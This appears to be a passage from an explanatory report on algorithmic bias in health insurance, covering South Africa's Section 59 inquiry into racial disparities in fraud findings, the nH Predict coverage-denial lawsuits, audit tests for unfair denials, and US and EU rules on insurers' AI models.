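| Share of investigations that find fraud | 10% | 10% |

A model trained on these records will rate group B as twice as risky. If the insurer divides its next 300 investigations in proportion to recorded fraud, it will again investigate 100 doctors in A and 200 in B, and the new results will seem to confirm the model. If it instead uses all 300 on group B because of its higher scores, it will find about 30 cases in B and none in A. Its records for the two years will then show five times as much fraud in B, although the doctors' behavior has not changed.

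Every finding of guilt in this example is correct, but it is unfair that a dishonest doctor in group B is twice as likely to be caught.

Here, both groups have a success rate of 10%, so the extra investigations of group B were unjustified. This check can fail if the investigators are also biased. If they wrongly found ten honest doctors in group B guilty, the group's success rate would rise to 15% and seem to justify the extra investigations.

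### South Africa's Section 59 investigation

South Africans call their private health insurers medical schemes. If a scheme pays a provider wrongly or loses money through fraud, Section 59 of the Medical Schemes Act lets it deduct the amount from the provider's future payments. In 2019, Black doctors and other health providers complained that schemes were targeting them, and the regulator appointed three lawyers to investigate. *Inquiry into Allegations of Unfair Racial Discrimination and Procedural Unfairness* (Ngcukaitobi, Hassim and Williams, 2025) gives the panel's final findings.

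The panel obtained lists of the providers that three organizations had found guilty of "fraud, waste and abuse" between 2012 and June 2019. The organizations were the Government Employees Medical Scheme (GEMS) and two companies that administer schemes, Discovery Health and Medscheme. The lists covered the final findings, not all the providers the software had flagged.

The lists did not include race, so the panel's statistician, Zaid Kimmie, inferred it from surnames. *Racial Bias in FWA Identification and FWA Outcomes* (Kimmie, 2019) explains that he combined 89,609 African, Arabic and Indian names from outside sources with 11,332 surnames that research assistants had picked from the provider register. He counted everyone else, including doubtful cases, as not Black. The panel's definition of Black included South Africans officially classified as coloured, most of whom have mixed ancestry.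 But critics quoted by Medical Brief said the method counted coloured practitioners and companies as white.

Random errors of this kind usually make a gap look smaller. When Kimmie switched 15% of each group to the other, the overall risk ratio fell from 1.42 to 1.26. The original ratio is the share of Black providers found guilty (6,314 of 19,903, or 31.7%) divided by the share of other providers found guilty (10,139 of 45,377, or 22.3%). It varied widely by profession, from 4.46 for social workers and 3.27 for psychologists to 1.0 for dentists and 0.84 for pharmacies.

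The schemes objected that Kimmie had included companies and ignored how often each provider dealt with their members. In 2023 he removed nearly 6,500 corporate practices and adjusted for the number of visits or claims, first using the raw number and then sorting providers into ten bands.

| Organization | Ratio in 2019 | Corporate practices removed | Also adjusted for number of visits | Adjusted for visit bands instead | Organization's own estimates |
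|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1.35 | 1.48 | 1.80 | 2.34 | 1.09 |
| GEMS | 1.80 | 1.99 | 2.39 | 1.57 | 1.28 |
| Medscheme | 3.31 | 3.41 | 3.41 | 3.38 | 0.88 to 2.99 |

Differences in the number of visits therefore do not explain the gaps, though they may account for part of the gap at GEMS. The panel's closing summary gives a range of 1.57 to 1.99 for GEMS, which leaves out the highest estimate, 2.39.

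Discovery's estimate of 1.09 depends mainly on an adjustment for direct payment, an arrangement in which the scheme pays the provider instead of reimbursing the patient. In 2019, 81% of Black providers and 65% of others received direct payment, which Discovery linked to greater opportunity for abuse. Kimmie refused to adjust for direct payment. He considered it a consequence of race because Black providers more often treat patients who cannot pay in advance. Both ratios can be useful, since the unadjusted one measures the whole gap in outcomes and the adjusted one comes closer to showing whether a scheme treated similar providers alike.

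The panel concluded from the ratios that Black providers had faced racial discrimination. This was a finding of fact about the years up to June 2019, and the panel chose not to decide whether the schemes had broken the Constitution or equality law. In its interim report, it had found unfair discrimination. The panel stressed that it was not calling the schemes racist.

### Software, tip-offs or investigators

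The overall risk ratio is the product of two others:

ratio of guilty findings = ratio of investigation rates × ratio of guilty findings among those investigated

Medscheme found Black providers guilty about 3.4 times as often as other providers. It could have investigated them 3.4 times as often and found the same share of each investigated group guilty. Or it could have investigated them 1.7 times as often and found those it investigated guilty twice as often. The panel couldn't tell which explanation was right because it had data only on the final result. It also assumed, without testing, that Black and other providers are equally likely to commit fraud.

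Kimmie found that none of the three organizations used race, an obvious proxy for race, or location in their detection software. That rules out the simplest form of bias, but software can still flag billing patterns that are more common among Black providers for innocent reasons. Staff then investigated the flagged providers and decided who was guilty. Investigators at Discovery could see surnames, but the data do not show whether this affected their decisions.

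Many cases began with a tip-off instead of a software flag. An industry association said in 2026 that tip-offs start eight in ten investigations, according to Moonstone's *High Court upholds medical schemes’ recovery powers* (2026). But tip-offs alone do not seem to explain the gaps. GEMS's own expert calculated a ratio of 1.30 for cases from its hotline and 1.24 for cases from its software. Medscheme's ratio was still 2.99 with tip-offs excluded. These software figures also include decisions staff made after the flag, so they don't isolate the algorithm's effect.

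The schemes rejected the findings. Moonstone's *BHF and Discovery challenge section 59 report’s conclusions* reports that Discovery called the methods flawed and unscientific, and that an industry body argued that the panel had confused correlation with causation. Kimmie had told the panel that he was making no claim about causes. The industry body also complained about corporate practices and differences in exposure, but it had not yet studied the final report, which adjusted for both.

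Business Day's *Discovery hits back at section 59 report calling findings flawed and unscientific* (2025) reported that another industry group said the panel had not identified any provider whom a scheme had investigated or punished without cause. But the panel had not tried to decide individual cases. Even if every guilty finding was right, schemes may have overlooked equally guilty providers who were not Black, as in the example with two groups of doctors.

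The panel recommended that schemes disclose how their software works, or at least give the regulator full access. Discovery had argued that publishing the details would help dishonest providers avoid detection. Moonstone's *CMS moves to rein in how medical schemes investigate fraud* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the regulator told schemes to review their algorithms and end practices that may lead to discriminatory outcomes. A binding code of conduct is to follow. Members of a parliamentary committee were unimpressed, and Parliament of South Africa (2026) said the regulator's briefing contained more hopes and intentions than measurable actions. In June 2026, the High Court upheld the schemes' power to recover money, but that case was not about racial discrimination.

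### How models enter claims review

Software that checks prior authorization requests against the insurer's coverage rules may approve clear cases and send the rest to a nurse or doctor. Other models predict how long a patient will need care, and a reviewer may rely on that prediction to decide when payment should stop.

Even a model that only approves requests can cause unequal denial rates. Suppose it approves 80% of requests from group A and 60% from group B, whose records are less complete. Human reviewers then deny 20% of the remaining requests in each group. The overall denial rate is 4% for A and 8% for B. A law that requires a clinician to make each denial would not prevent this difference.

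### Three different allegations

Public arguments about AI and denied claims often combine three allegations that need different evidence.

| Allegation | Evidence needed | What would not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer wrongly denied care | Patients who met the coverage rules but received a denial | Proof that software made the decision |
| Nobody properly reviewed the denial | Records of who opened the file, what they read and whether they could overrule the software | Proof that the denial was correct |
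| The insurer denied some groups unfairly often | Denials and mistakes by group, among comparable requests | A high denial rate overall |

The best-known US lawsuit mainly concerns the second allegation. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans say the company breached their insurance agreements by using a program called nH Predict to deny them care. The dispute is over post-acute care, such as rehabilitation after a hospital stay. The surviving claims depend on UnitedHealth's promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

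The plaintiffs have gained access to evidence but have not won the case. In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a broad set of documents about its use of AI in claims, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until September 14 to submit expert evidence on whether the case should proceed as a class action. In August, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence, according to Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026).

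Members of two other insurers filed related suits in 2023. Those suing Humana allege that it used nH Predict to override their doctors and wrongly deny care. Those suing Cigna allege that its doctors used an algorithm to reject claims in bulk without opening patients' files. None of the three suits is based on a difference in denials between racial or other groups.

There is little evidence on the third allegation. Hoagland and colleagues found income and racial gaps in denials of preventive care, but their data end in 2020, and they did not compare claims that a model had handled with other claims. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have isolated a model's effect on denials by race, income or disability.

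### Tests an insurer or auditor can run

For claims review, the auditor should take a random sample of approved and denied requests from each group. Clinicians who do not know the original decision or the patient's group then judge whether each request met the coverage rules. For each group, the auditor calculates

wrongful denial rate = eligible requests denied / all eligible requests

An insurer can deny two groups' requests at the same rate but make more mistakes with one group. Suppose it denies ten of 100 requests from each group and approves no ineligible requests. All ten denied requests from group A were ineligible, but only two of those from group B were. The insurer therefore wrongly denied none of group A's 90 eligible requests and eight of group B's 98, or about 8%.

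The insurer can isolate the model's effect by showing its recommendations to randomly chosen reviewers and comparing their decisions for each group with those of the other reviewers. If the model approves some requests automatically, the insurer should also send a random share of those to reviewers who don't know about the approval.

Appeals are a cheaper source of evidence, but the patients who appeal may differ from those who don't. Suppose the insurer makes 1,000 denials in each group, and 300 of each are wrong. Of the wrongly denied patients, 60 in group A and 15 in group B appeal, and all of them win. Another 15 patients in each group appeal against correct denials and lose. The appeal success rate is 80% for A and 50% for B, so the insurer appears to make fewer mistakes with group B, although its error rate is 30% for both. An auditor should report how many people in each group appeal,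 and review some denials that nobody appealed.

For fraud, the most useful test is to investigate a random sample of providers whom neither the software nor a tip-off has flagged. In the example with two groups of doctors, investigating 200 such doctors in each group would uncover about 20 cases of fraud in each, which would show that group B was not riskier. But with samples of that size, each estimated fraud rate could easily be off by four percentage points, so detecting a small difference would take many more investigations.

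If the insurer knows the probability that it would investigate each provider, it can also correct the training data:

estimated fraud cases = Σ 1 / pᵢ

The sum runs over the cases found, and pᵢ is provider i's probability of being investigated. Each case found in group A counts as ten and each case found in group B as five, so the estimate is 100 for both groups. The correction fails if some providers have no chance of being investigated, which is another reason to include random checks.

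The insurer should also compare groups at every stage, from being flagged to being investigated, found guilty and penalized. It should analyze cases flagged by software separately from those that began with a tip-off. Hiding providers' names from investigators where possible would help show whether the names influence decisions.

Ngcukaitobi and colleagues recommend calculating a risk ratio for each profession every year. Many of these ratios will be imprecise. The estimated ratio for diagnostic radiologists at Discovery in 2014 was 2.5, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.51 to 9.05. With 26 professions and a 5% significance threshold, a scheme that treated everyone equally would still have about one false alarm a year on average. Schemes could pool several years of data for small professions and investigate further when a gap persists.

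## Complying with insurance, civil rights and AI law

The law requires only some of the tests and records described so far. An insurer's legal duties depend on the product, the place and the decision the model supports. The table lists the main rules for health insurers as of December 2026.

| Rule | What it covers | Does it bind now? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 of the ACA | Insurers that receive federal health funding | Yes |
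| Section 1557's rule on patient care decision support tools | Tools that support clinical decisions, including prior authorization | Compliance date was May 1, 2025 |
| Colorado's 2021 statute on external consumer data | Marketing, underwriting, pricing and claims in most kinds of personal insurance | Yes, though part of it depends on further rules |
| Colorado's Regulation 10-1-1 | Individual life insurance, personal car insurance and health benefit plans | Yes, with full compliance due from health insurers by July 1, 2026 |
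| New York's 2024 circular letter | Underwriting and pricing by insurers licensed in the state | Guidance on laws that bind |
| The NAIC model bulletin | All kinds of insurance, in states that have issued it | Guidance on laws that bind |
| State laws on automated claims decisions | Health plans under state regulation | Yes, in California, Texas and several other states |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment and pricing of individuals in life and health insurance | Partly; the main duties were due in August 2026, subject to a proposed delay |

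The state rules largely don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act, the federal law on workplace benefits, prevents states from regulating these self-funded plans as insurers.

### Avoiding forbidden discrimination

Colorado has the most specific American law on insurers' use of purchased data. *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021), in the Colorado Revised Statutes, bans unfair discrimination based on race, colour, religion, disability, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity or expression, and ethnic or national origin. The ban covers marketing, underwriting, pricing, utilization management, payment methods and claims management, so an insurer can break the law by using a marketing model that has no effect on premiums.

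Under the statute, the use of external data or a model built on them is unfairly discriminatory if three conditions hold:

1. The data or model correlates with a protected attribute.
2. Using it has a disproportionately negative outcome for the protected group.
3. That outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and underwriting costs.

The third condition is likely to decide most disputes about prices. Suppose purchased data lead an insurer to charge employers with many Hispanic workers $60 more per member per month, but care for those members costs only $40 more. The insurer would have to justify the other $20. If care costs the full $60 more, the insurer would have no excess to justify, even if the data predict cost only because they reveal ethnicity.

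Read this way, the definition could permit proxy discrimination. In the earlier two-area example, area was only a proxy for group membership, but the price gap would meet the third condition because it matched the gap in average costs. The regulator could interpret "reasonable" more strictly, and the statute's definition could also cover other forms of unfair discrimination. The regulator has not yet adopted a test for health insurance that would resolve this question.

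The main federal rule, Section 1557 of the ACA, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal funding. Insurers that offer Medicare Advantage or sell subsidized plans on an ACA exchange receive such funding. Under 2024 regulations from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), if such an insurer's main business is health insurance, the ban covers all its operations, including unsubsidized plans.

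The same regulations bar insurers from discriminating through patient care decision support tools, which are tools, automated or not, that support clinical decisions. Insurers must also make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or another protected attribute, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. HHS explained that these requirements cover tools for prior authorization and medical necessity decisions, but not tools for billing or fraud detection.

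Checking a tool's inputs for protected traits can miss bias. The commercial tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019 was biased but did not use race as an input, so this check would not have flagged it. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply to the tool.

The tools rule does not apply to an ordinary pricing model, because setting a premium is not a clinical decision. Section 1557 itself still applies to the insurer, and the HHS regulations also bar insurers from denying or limiting cover, adding cost-sharing, or designing benefits and marketing in ways that discriminate on the protected grounds. An insurer that put race into a pricing model would therefore break federal law. The law is less clear on a race-neutral model that raises prices for one group. Its legality depends largely on disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral rule can be illegal if it harms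 a protected group more than others without adequate justification.

In April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. That December, the Department of Justice removed disparate impact from its own regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans race discrimination in federally funded programmes. The change did not amend HHS's separate Title VI regulations. Private lawsuits cannot easily replace federal enforcement, because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that individuals cannot sue to enforce Title VI's disparate-impact regulations, and courts have often applied the same limit to race claims under Section 1557.

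None of this legalizes intentional discrimination. The April order did not repeal any state law, but it instructed the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state laws on disparate impact.

A second order, in December 2025, directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a legislative proposal to override them. The order criticized a Colorado law on AI discrimination, not the insurance statute. Levy (2026) reports in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* that six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway and Congress had stalled.

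An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 gives state insurance rules extra protection, because a federal statute normally does not override them unless the statute specifically relates to insurance. Congress could still expressly override Colorado's rules.

### Governing and documenting models

Colorado's governance rule applied only to life insurers at first. The Colorado Division of Insurance extended it to car and health insurers on October 15, 2025, according to its *Notice of Adoption*. *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* requires health insurers that use external consumer data, or models that use such data, to have a documented system for finding and correcting unfair discrimination. The board or one of its committees must oversee the system.

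For health plans, external consumer data include credit scores, social media habits, locations, purchases, home ownership, education, court records and readings from connected devices. They also include risk scores built from such data, so the rule still applies when an insurer buys a score instead of the underlying records. The regulation excludes a person's medical records but does not define them, which leaves some doubt about whether a prescription history bought from a supplier is exempt. An insurer that treats it as exempt should write down its reasons.

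The statute names many protected attributes, but the regulation requires a system for finding unfair discrimination only "with respect to race". An insurer could comply with the regulation and still violate the statute by discriminating against disabled people.

The NAIC's model bulletin, adopted in December 2023, is broader but less demanding. It covers AI in every line of insurance and at every stage from product design to claims, whether or not the model uses purchased data. Around half of the states have issued it in some form. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for governing AI, with stricter controls where a mistake could do more harm, and should check the AI systems they buy. The bulletin explains how existing laws on unfair trade practices, claims and corporate governance apply to AI, and does not create a new offence.

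New York's Department of Financial Services issued a narrower circular letter in July 2024, covering only the use of AI systems and external consumer data in underwriting and pricing. Like the bulletin, it expects board oversight, written policies and control over suppliers, but it goes much further on testing. Both documents interpret existing law, so if a health insurer ignored the letter, any violation would be of the underlying insurance and civil rights statutes.

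### Testing for unfair discrimination

Colorado does not yet require health insurers to run quantitative tests. The statute requires the regulator to write testing rules for each type of insurance, but the regulator has not adopted any, and the waiver it extended in June 2026 still excuses health insurers from describing such tests.

The 2023 version of the governance regulation required life insurers to document any testing they did to detect unfair discrimination. The amended version refers instead to quantitative testing under the regulator's requirements. A health insurer can therefore file its report without giving the size of any price gap. But it still needs a system designed to determine whether its data and models may discriminate by race, and it would have difficulty showing that the system works if it ran no tests.

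Colorado's statute requires future rules to give insurers a reasonable time to fix an unfair model and to let them use data sources and models that the regulator has already assessed and cleared. Traditional underwriting practices do not need testing on their own, but the test can include them when an insurer combines them with purchased data in one model. The statute does not require insurers to ask anyone's race.

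New York's letter sets out a sequence for the insurer to follow:

1. Check whether the data or model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group.
2. If it does, look for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation.
3. If there is one, search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would reasonably meet the same business need.

The department suggests several statistics, such as ratios of approval rates and differences in average outcomes, but does not set a passing score. Insurers may use data they already have or infer protected attributes with accepted statistical methods.

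The third step of New York's test requires more of an insurer than Colorado's definition does. If an area factor matches average costs, that might be enough in Colorado. In New York, it also matters whether the insurer could recalibrate the factor and keep nearly the same accuracy. In the car insurance comparison described earlier, averaging sex out of the price increased prediction error by only 0.5%. An insurer with a similar result would struggle to argue that it had no reasonable alternative.

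New York also bans health rating in its individual and small-group markets, so the letter affects those markets less than it affects larger groups and products that insurers can underwrite.

### Informing members and limiting automated denials

Colorado requires health insurers to have a process for handling complaints and questions about external data and the models that use them. After an adverse decision, an insurer must give people the information they need "to take meaningful action". It may use its existing grievance and appeal procedures for this. A letter that mentions only a "proprietary risk score" would probably not be enough, because the member could not tell which fact to dispute.

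New York expects an insurer that refuses coverage or charges more to give its specific reasons, including the information it relied on and where that information came from. The insurer cannot withhold these details on the grounds that a supplier's formula is secret. Credit reporting and health privacy laws impose separate duties.

For denied treatment, several states now regulate who makes the decision:

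- California has barred AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity since January 2025. A doctor or another qualified clinician must decide. The tool must take account of the patient's own records and may not rely only on group data.
- Maryland has had a similar law since October 2025.
- Texas bars reviewers from using an automated system to make any part of a decision to deny care, though they may use one for administrative support or fraud detection.
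- Nebraska has barred insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a denial since January 2026.
- Arizona has required a medical director to review denials based on medical necessity personally since July 2026.

A clinician who spends ten seconds approving the software's recommendation may be enough to satisfy a "sole basis" rule, but Texas's wording leaves less room for that. Colorado's governance regulation makes a provider acting for the insurer "ultimately responsible" when purchased data, or a model that uses them, informs a decision to change or deny care. A federal rule requires Medicare Advantage plans to base their decisions on the individual patient's circumstances.

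These laws address the complaint that nobody properly reviewed a denial, but they do much less about unequal denial rates. As in the earlier example, an insurer whose model only approves requests can comply with all of them and still deny one group twice as often as another.

### Answering a regulator: the NAIC pilot

State regulators can already examine an insurer's models under their general powers, but they have lacked a common set of questions. Twelve states tried out such a set, the NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool, in 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* says the trial was planned to run from March to September and warns that some states could make participation mandatory.

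The questionnaire has four parts. In the first, a company reports how many AI systems it uses in each area, such as marketing, underwriting or prior authorization, and counts generalized linear models, generative AI and other machine learning separately. The second part covers governance, the third high-risk models and the fourth their data. Regulators can stop after the first part if the answers show little risk, and they can accept an answer the company has already given to another state.

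Some states used the questions in examinations they had already planned, while others sent them separately, according to the August minutes of NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). Regulators from the pilot states met almost weekly to share their observations.

The published results are more about the questionnaire than the insurers. NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, which summarizes changes to the questionnaire, shows that regulators added questions that directly ask companies to list their models, explain how they can account for a model's output, and describe how they oversee models bought from third parties. Companies must also explain which models they consider important enough to report. Where a model affects consumers directly, regulators now ask whether a person is involved, how the company finds errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced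 the system. The summary includes no price gaps, denial rates or other measures of bias.

Insurers had objected before the pilot began. Hilton's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* reports heavy criticism from trade groups. ACLI, the life insurers' association, wanted regulators to develop the questions more thoroughly first, keep them simple and protect confidential answers, according to its *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025). NAIC's *AI System Evaluation Tools* (2025) records a complaint from Texas and several trade groups that the NAIC was not coordinating the work properly with its other projects. Hall Benefits Law's *Blue Cross Advocates For Less Regulation Of AI By States* (2026) describes one of the health insurers' campaigns.

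Regulators addressed some of these objections. They had deliberately kept the pilot broad so they could narrow the questions later, according to the February minutes of NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). The minutes also record a proposal to clarify that the governance questions create no new requirements, and the later draft includes such wording. Confidentiality depends on each state's examination powers, so protection may vary.

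The August timetable provided for two more rounds of public comment before regulators considered the final version at the autumn meeting, which *NAIC Advances Capital, Solvency Measures at Summer Meeting* (2026) lists for November 14–17. Regulators could choose whether to use even the final version. An insurer's duty to answer would come from a state's examination powers, and the law on whether a model is unfair would not change.

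Two of the pilot states have started work on their own rules. California is collecting information on insurers' AI and planning a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). Connecticut has proposed continuous testing of AI in underwriting and claims, and would require insurers to have a way to halt unauthorized AI actions, Rodriguez reports in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (2026). Neither step imposes a new duty on insurers yet.

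### A group insurer's file in Colorado

Suppose an insurer sells health plans to large employers in Colorado. It buys estimates of household income and home ownership, turns them into a risk score, and uses the score to adjust the standard rate in its quotes.

The insurer first has to decide whether Colorado's rules cover group policies. The statute exempts most insurers that issue commercial policies, and somebody could argue that a policy sold to an employer is commercial. But the regulation applies to health benefit plans with no exception for employer groups, whereas it covers life insurance only under individual policies. It is therefore safer to treat the score as covered.

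The left column of the table follows the regulation's 14 requirements. The right column suggests what would satisfy each one for this model.

| Required component | What the file could contain |
|---|---|
| Governing principles | The company's aims for using purchased data, and how it intends to prevent unfair discrimination |
| Board oversight | Minutes showing that the board or a committee reviewed the system |
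| Senior management's responsibility | Who sets the strategy, who can approve or stop the score, and the reports they receive |
| A group drawn from several departments | The names or roles of members from legal, actuarial, underwriting, data science and other relevant teams |
| A provider's responsibility for denied care | A note that the score affects only quotes, and a procedure in case staff later use it in prior authorization |
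| Policies for design, testing and use | Assigned roles, staff training, and evidence that the income and housing data are credible and relevant to medical costs |
| Complaints and questions | How an employer or worker can learn what data the insurer used and dispute an error |
| Risk ranking | Why the company rates the score as high or low risk, considering its effect on members |
| Inventory | Each data source and model version, with its purpose and output |
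| Changes to the inventory | What changed between versions, and why |
| Quantitative testing | A note that the state has no test for health insurers yet and has waived this description |
| Monitoring | Checks on whether predictions are drifting away from actual costs |
| Choice of suppliers | How the company chose the data supplier, and what it intended to use the data for |
| Annual review | The date, findings and resulting changes |

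The insurer remains responsible for the file even if a supplier built the score. A supplier that wants to protect its methods may send documents directly to the regulator, so the insurer should make that cooperation a term of the contract.

The insurer also files a report of at most ten pages every July 1, which must give the title and qualifications of the person responsible for each requirement. An officer must sign it and attest that the company complies, or else submit a plan for correcting the problem. A company that uses no external data files a signed statement saying so each December, and must report before it starts using any. Penalties for breaking the regulation range from fines to the loss of a licence.

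The insurer should add its own test of the score, although the state does not yet prescribe one. It could compare quotes with and without the score for employers with different workforces, then check whether the score predicts costs equally well for each. Without these results, the officer would be signing a statement about the company's controls with little evidence of how the score affects prices.

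### European law

The EU AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems used for risk assessment and pricing of individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk. It does not list car insurance, home insurance or ordinary claims handling by private health insurers as high-risk uses. The act may therefore place fewer requirements on a model that denies coverage for treatment than on one that sets premiums.

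It is less clear whether the category covers group policies, because it refers to "natural persons" and an employer is not one. An insurer that scores each worker and adds up the results is assessing individuals' risk, so it should probably assume that the category applies. It has a better case for being outside the category if its model uses only the employer's total past claims.

A company that builds a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine its training data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. The company must assess the system against these requirements and register it before use. An insurer that uses a system built by someone else must follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee it and inform the people it affects. Before first using a system in this category, the insurer must also assess its effect on people's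 fundamental rights. An insurer that builds its own model has both sets of duties. People can request an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

The EU's AI Act has banned certain AI practices since February 2025, and its duties on high-risk insurance models were originally set to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these duties until December 2, 2027 at the latest. An insurer can rely on the later date only if the amended text has appeared in the EU's Official Journal. Systems in use before the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, and a major retraining could well count as such a change.

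The act also answers a question that American insurers face without clear rules: when a company may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias. It allows this for high-risk systems if it is strictly necessary and all of these conditions are met:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
- The company limits reuse of the data and protects people's identities, for example with pseudonyms.
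- Only authorized staff can see the data, under strict controls.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the storage period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The ban on sharing makes this permission difficult to use for the trusted third party that Zhang and colleagues propose. The third party would need its own legal basis for holding data on people's ethnicity. Sex and age do not count as sensitive data under European privacy law, so testing for bias by sex is legally easier than by ethnicity.

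Existing insurance law still applies to models outside the high-risk category. In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, which coordinates national supervisors, issued an opinion on how that law applies to AI. Like the NAIC bulletin, the opinion interprets existing duties. It covers fairness, data quality, records, explanations and human oversight, and the authority expects stronger controls where the possible harm is greater. For a European insurer's fraud, marketing and claims models, the opinion is therefore a more useful guide than the high-risk rules.

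### Outcome tests or existing insurance law

The argument for outcome tests is that documents cannot show how a model affects different groups. The Colorado insurer could complete all 14 items and still have a score that works as a proxy for race. The inventory and the minutes might not reveal this, because the people who wrote them might not know it.

Some evidence suggests that insurers can describe their controls more easily than they can demonstrate them. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a company that rates insurers' financial strength, told state regulators that the most consistent answer he hears about governance is that a human is involved. He had seen little documentation, though AM Best does not collect it systematically. According to NAIC's August minutes, he suggested looking for a case in which a person challenged or changed a result, and said a dashboard that never changes anything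 is weak evidence. An outcome test would similarly require evidence of fairness in practice.

Those who prefer existing law can reply that it already forbids unfair discrimination, whatever tool the insurer uses. Regulators can demand an insurer's models and data and penalize it for unjustified prices. A new numerical test adds costs, especially for small companies, and may wrongly flag an insurer if it uses race estimated from names and addresses. Because ACA plans already face limits on rating factors, testing their individual prices would reveal little.

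The disagreement is partly about what counts as unfair. Insurance law has traditionally allowed a higher price that matches a higher cost. If that is the right standard, an outcome test mainly finds pricing errors, and an insurer that can prove its prices match its costs should pass. If proxy discrimination is unfair even when the price matches the cost, that proof isn't enough, and the regulator has to decide which risk factors are acceptable, as Colorado did in its draft for life insurers.

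The argument for testing outcomes is strongest in care programmes and claims review, because an insurer cannot defend a mistake there by showing that the patient was expensive, and auditors can compare the decision with the patient's medical need. For large employers' premiums, where many results will be uncertain, a regulator could first require insurers to report gaps and their margins of error, and set a passing score later.

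The public may see little of the results. Material that insurers submit under the Colorado Revised Statutes is confidential, and plaintiffs in private lawsuits cannot obtain it from the regulator or use it as evidence. The commissioner may publish combined or de-identified figures, which would show how large the gaps are across the market but not which insurer caused them.
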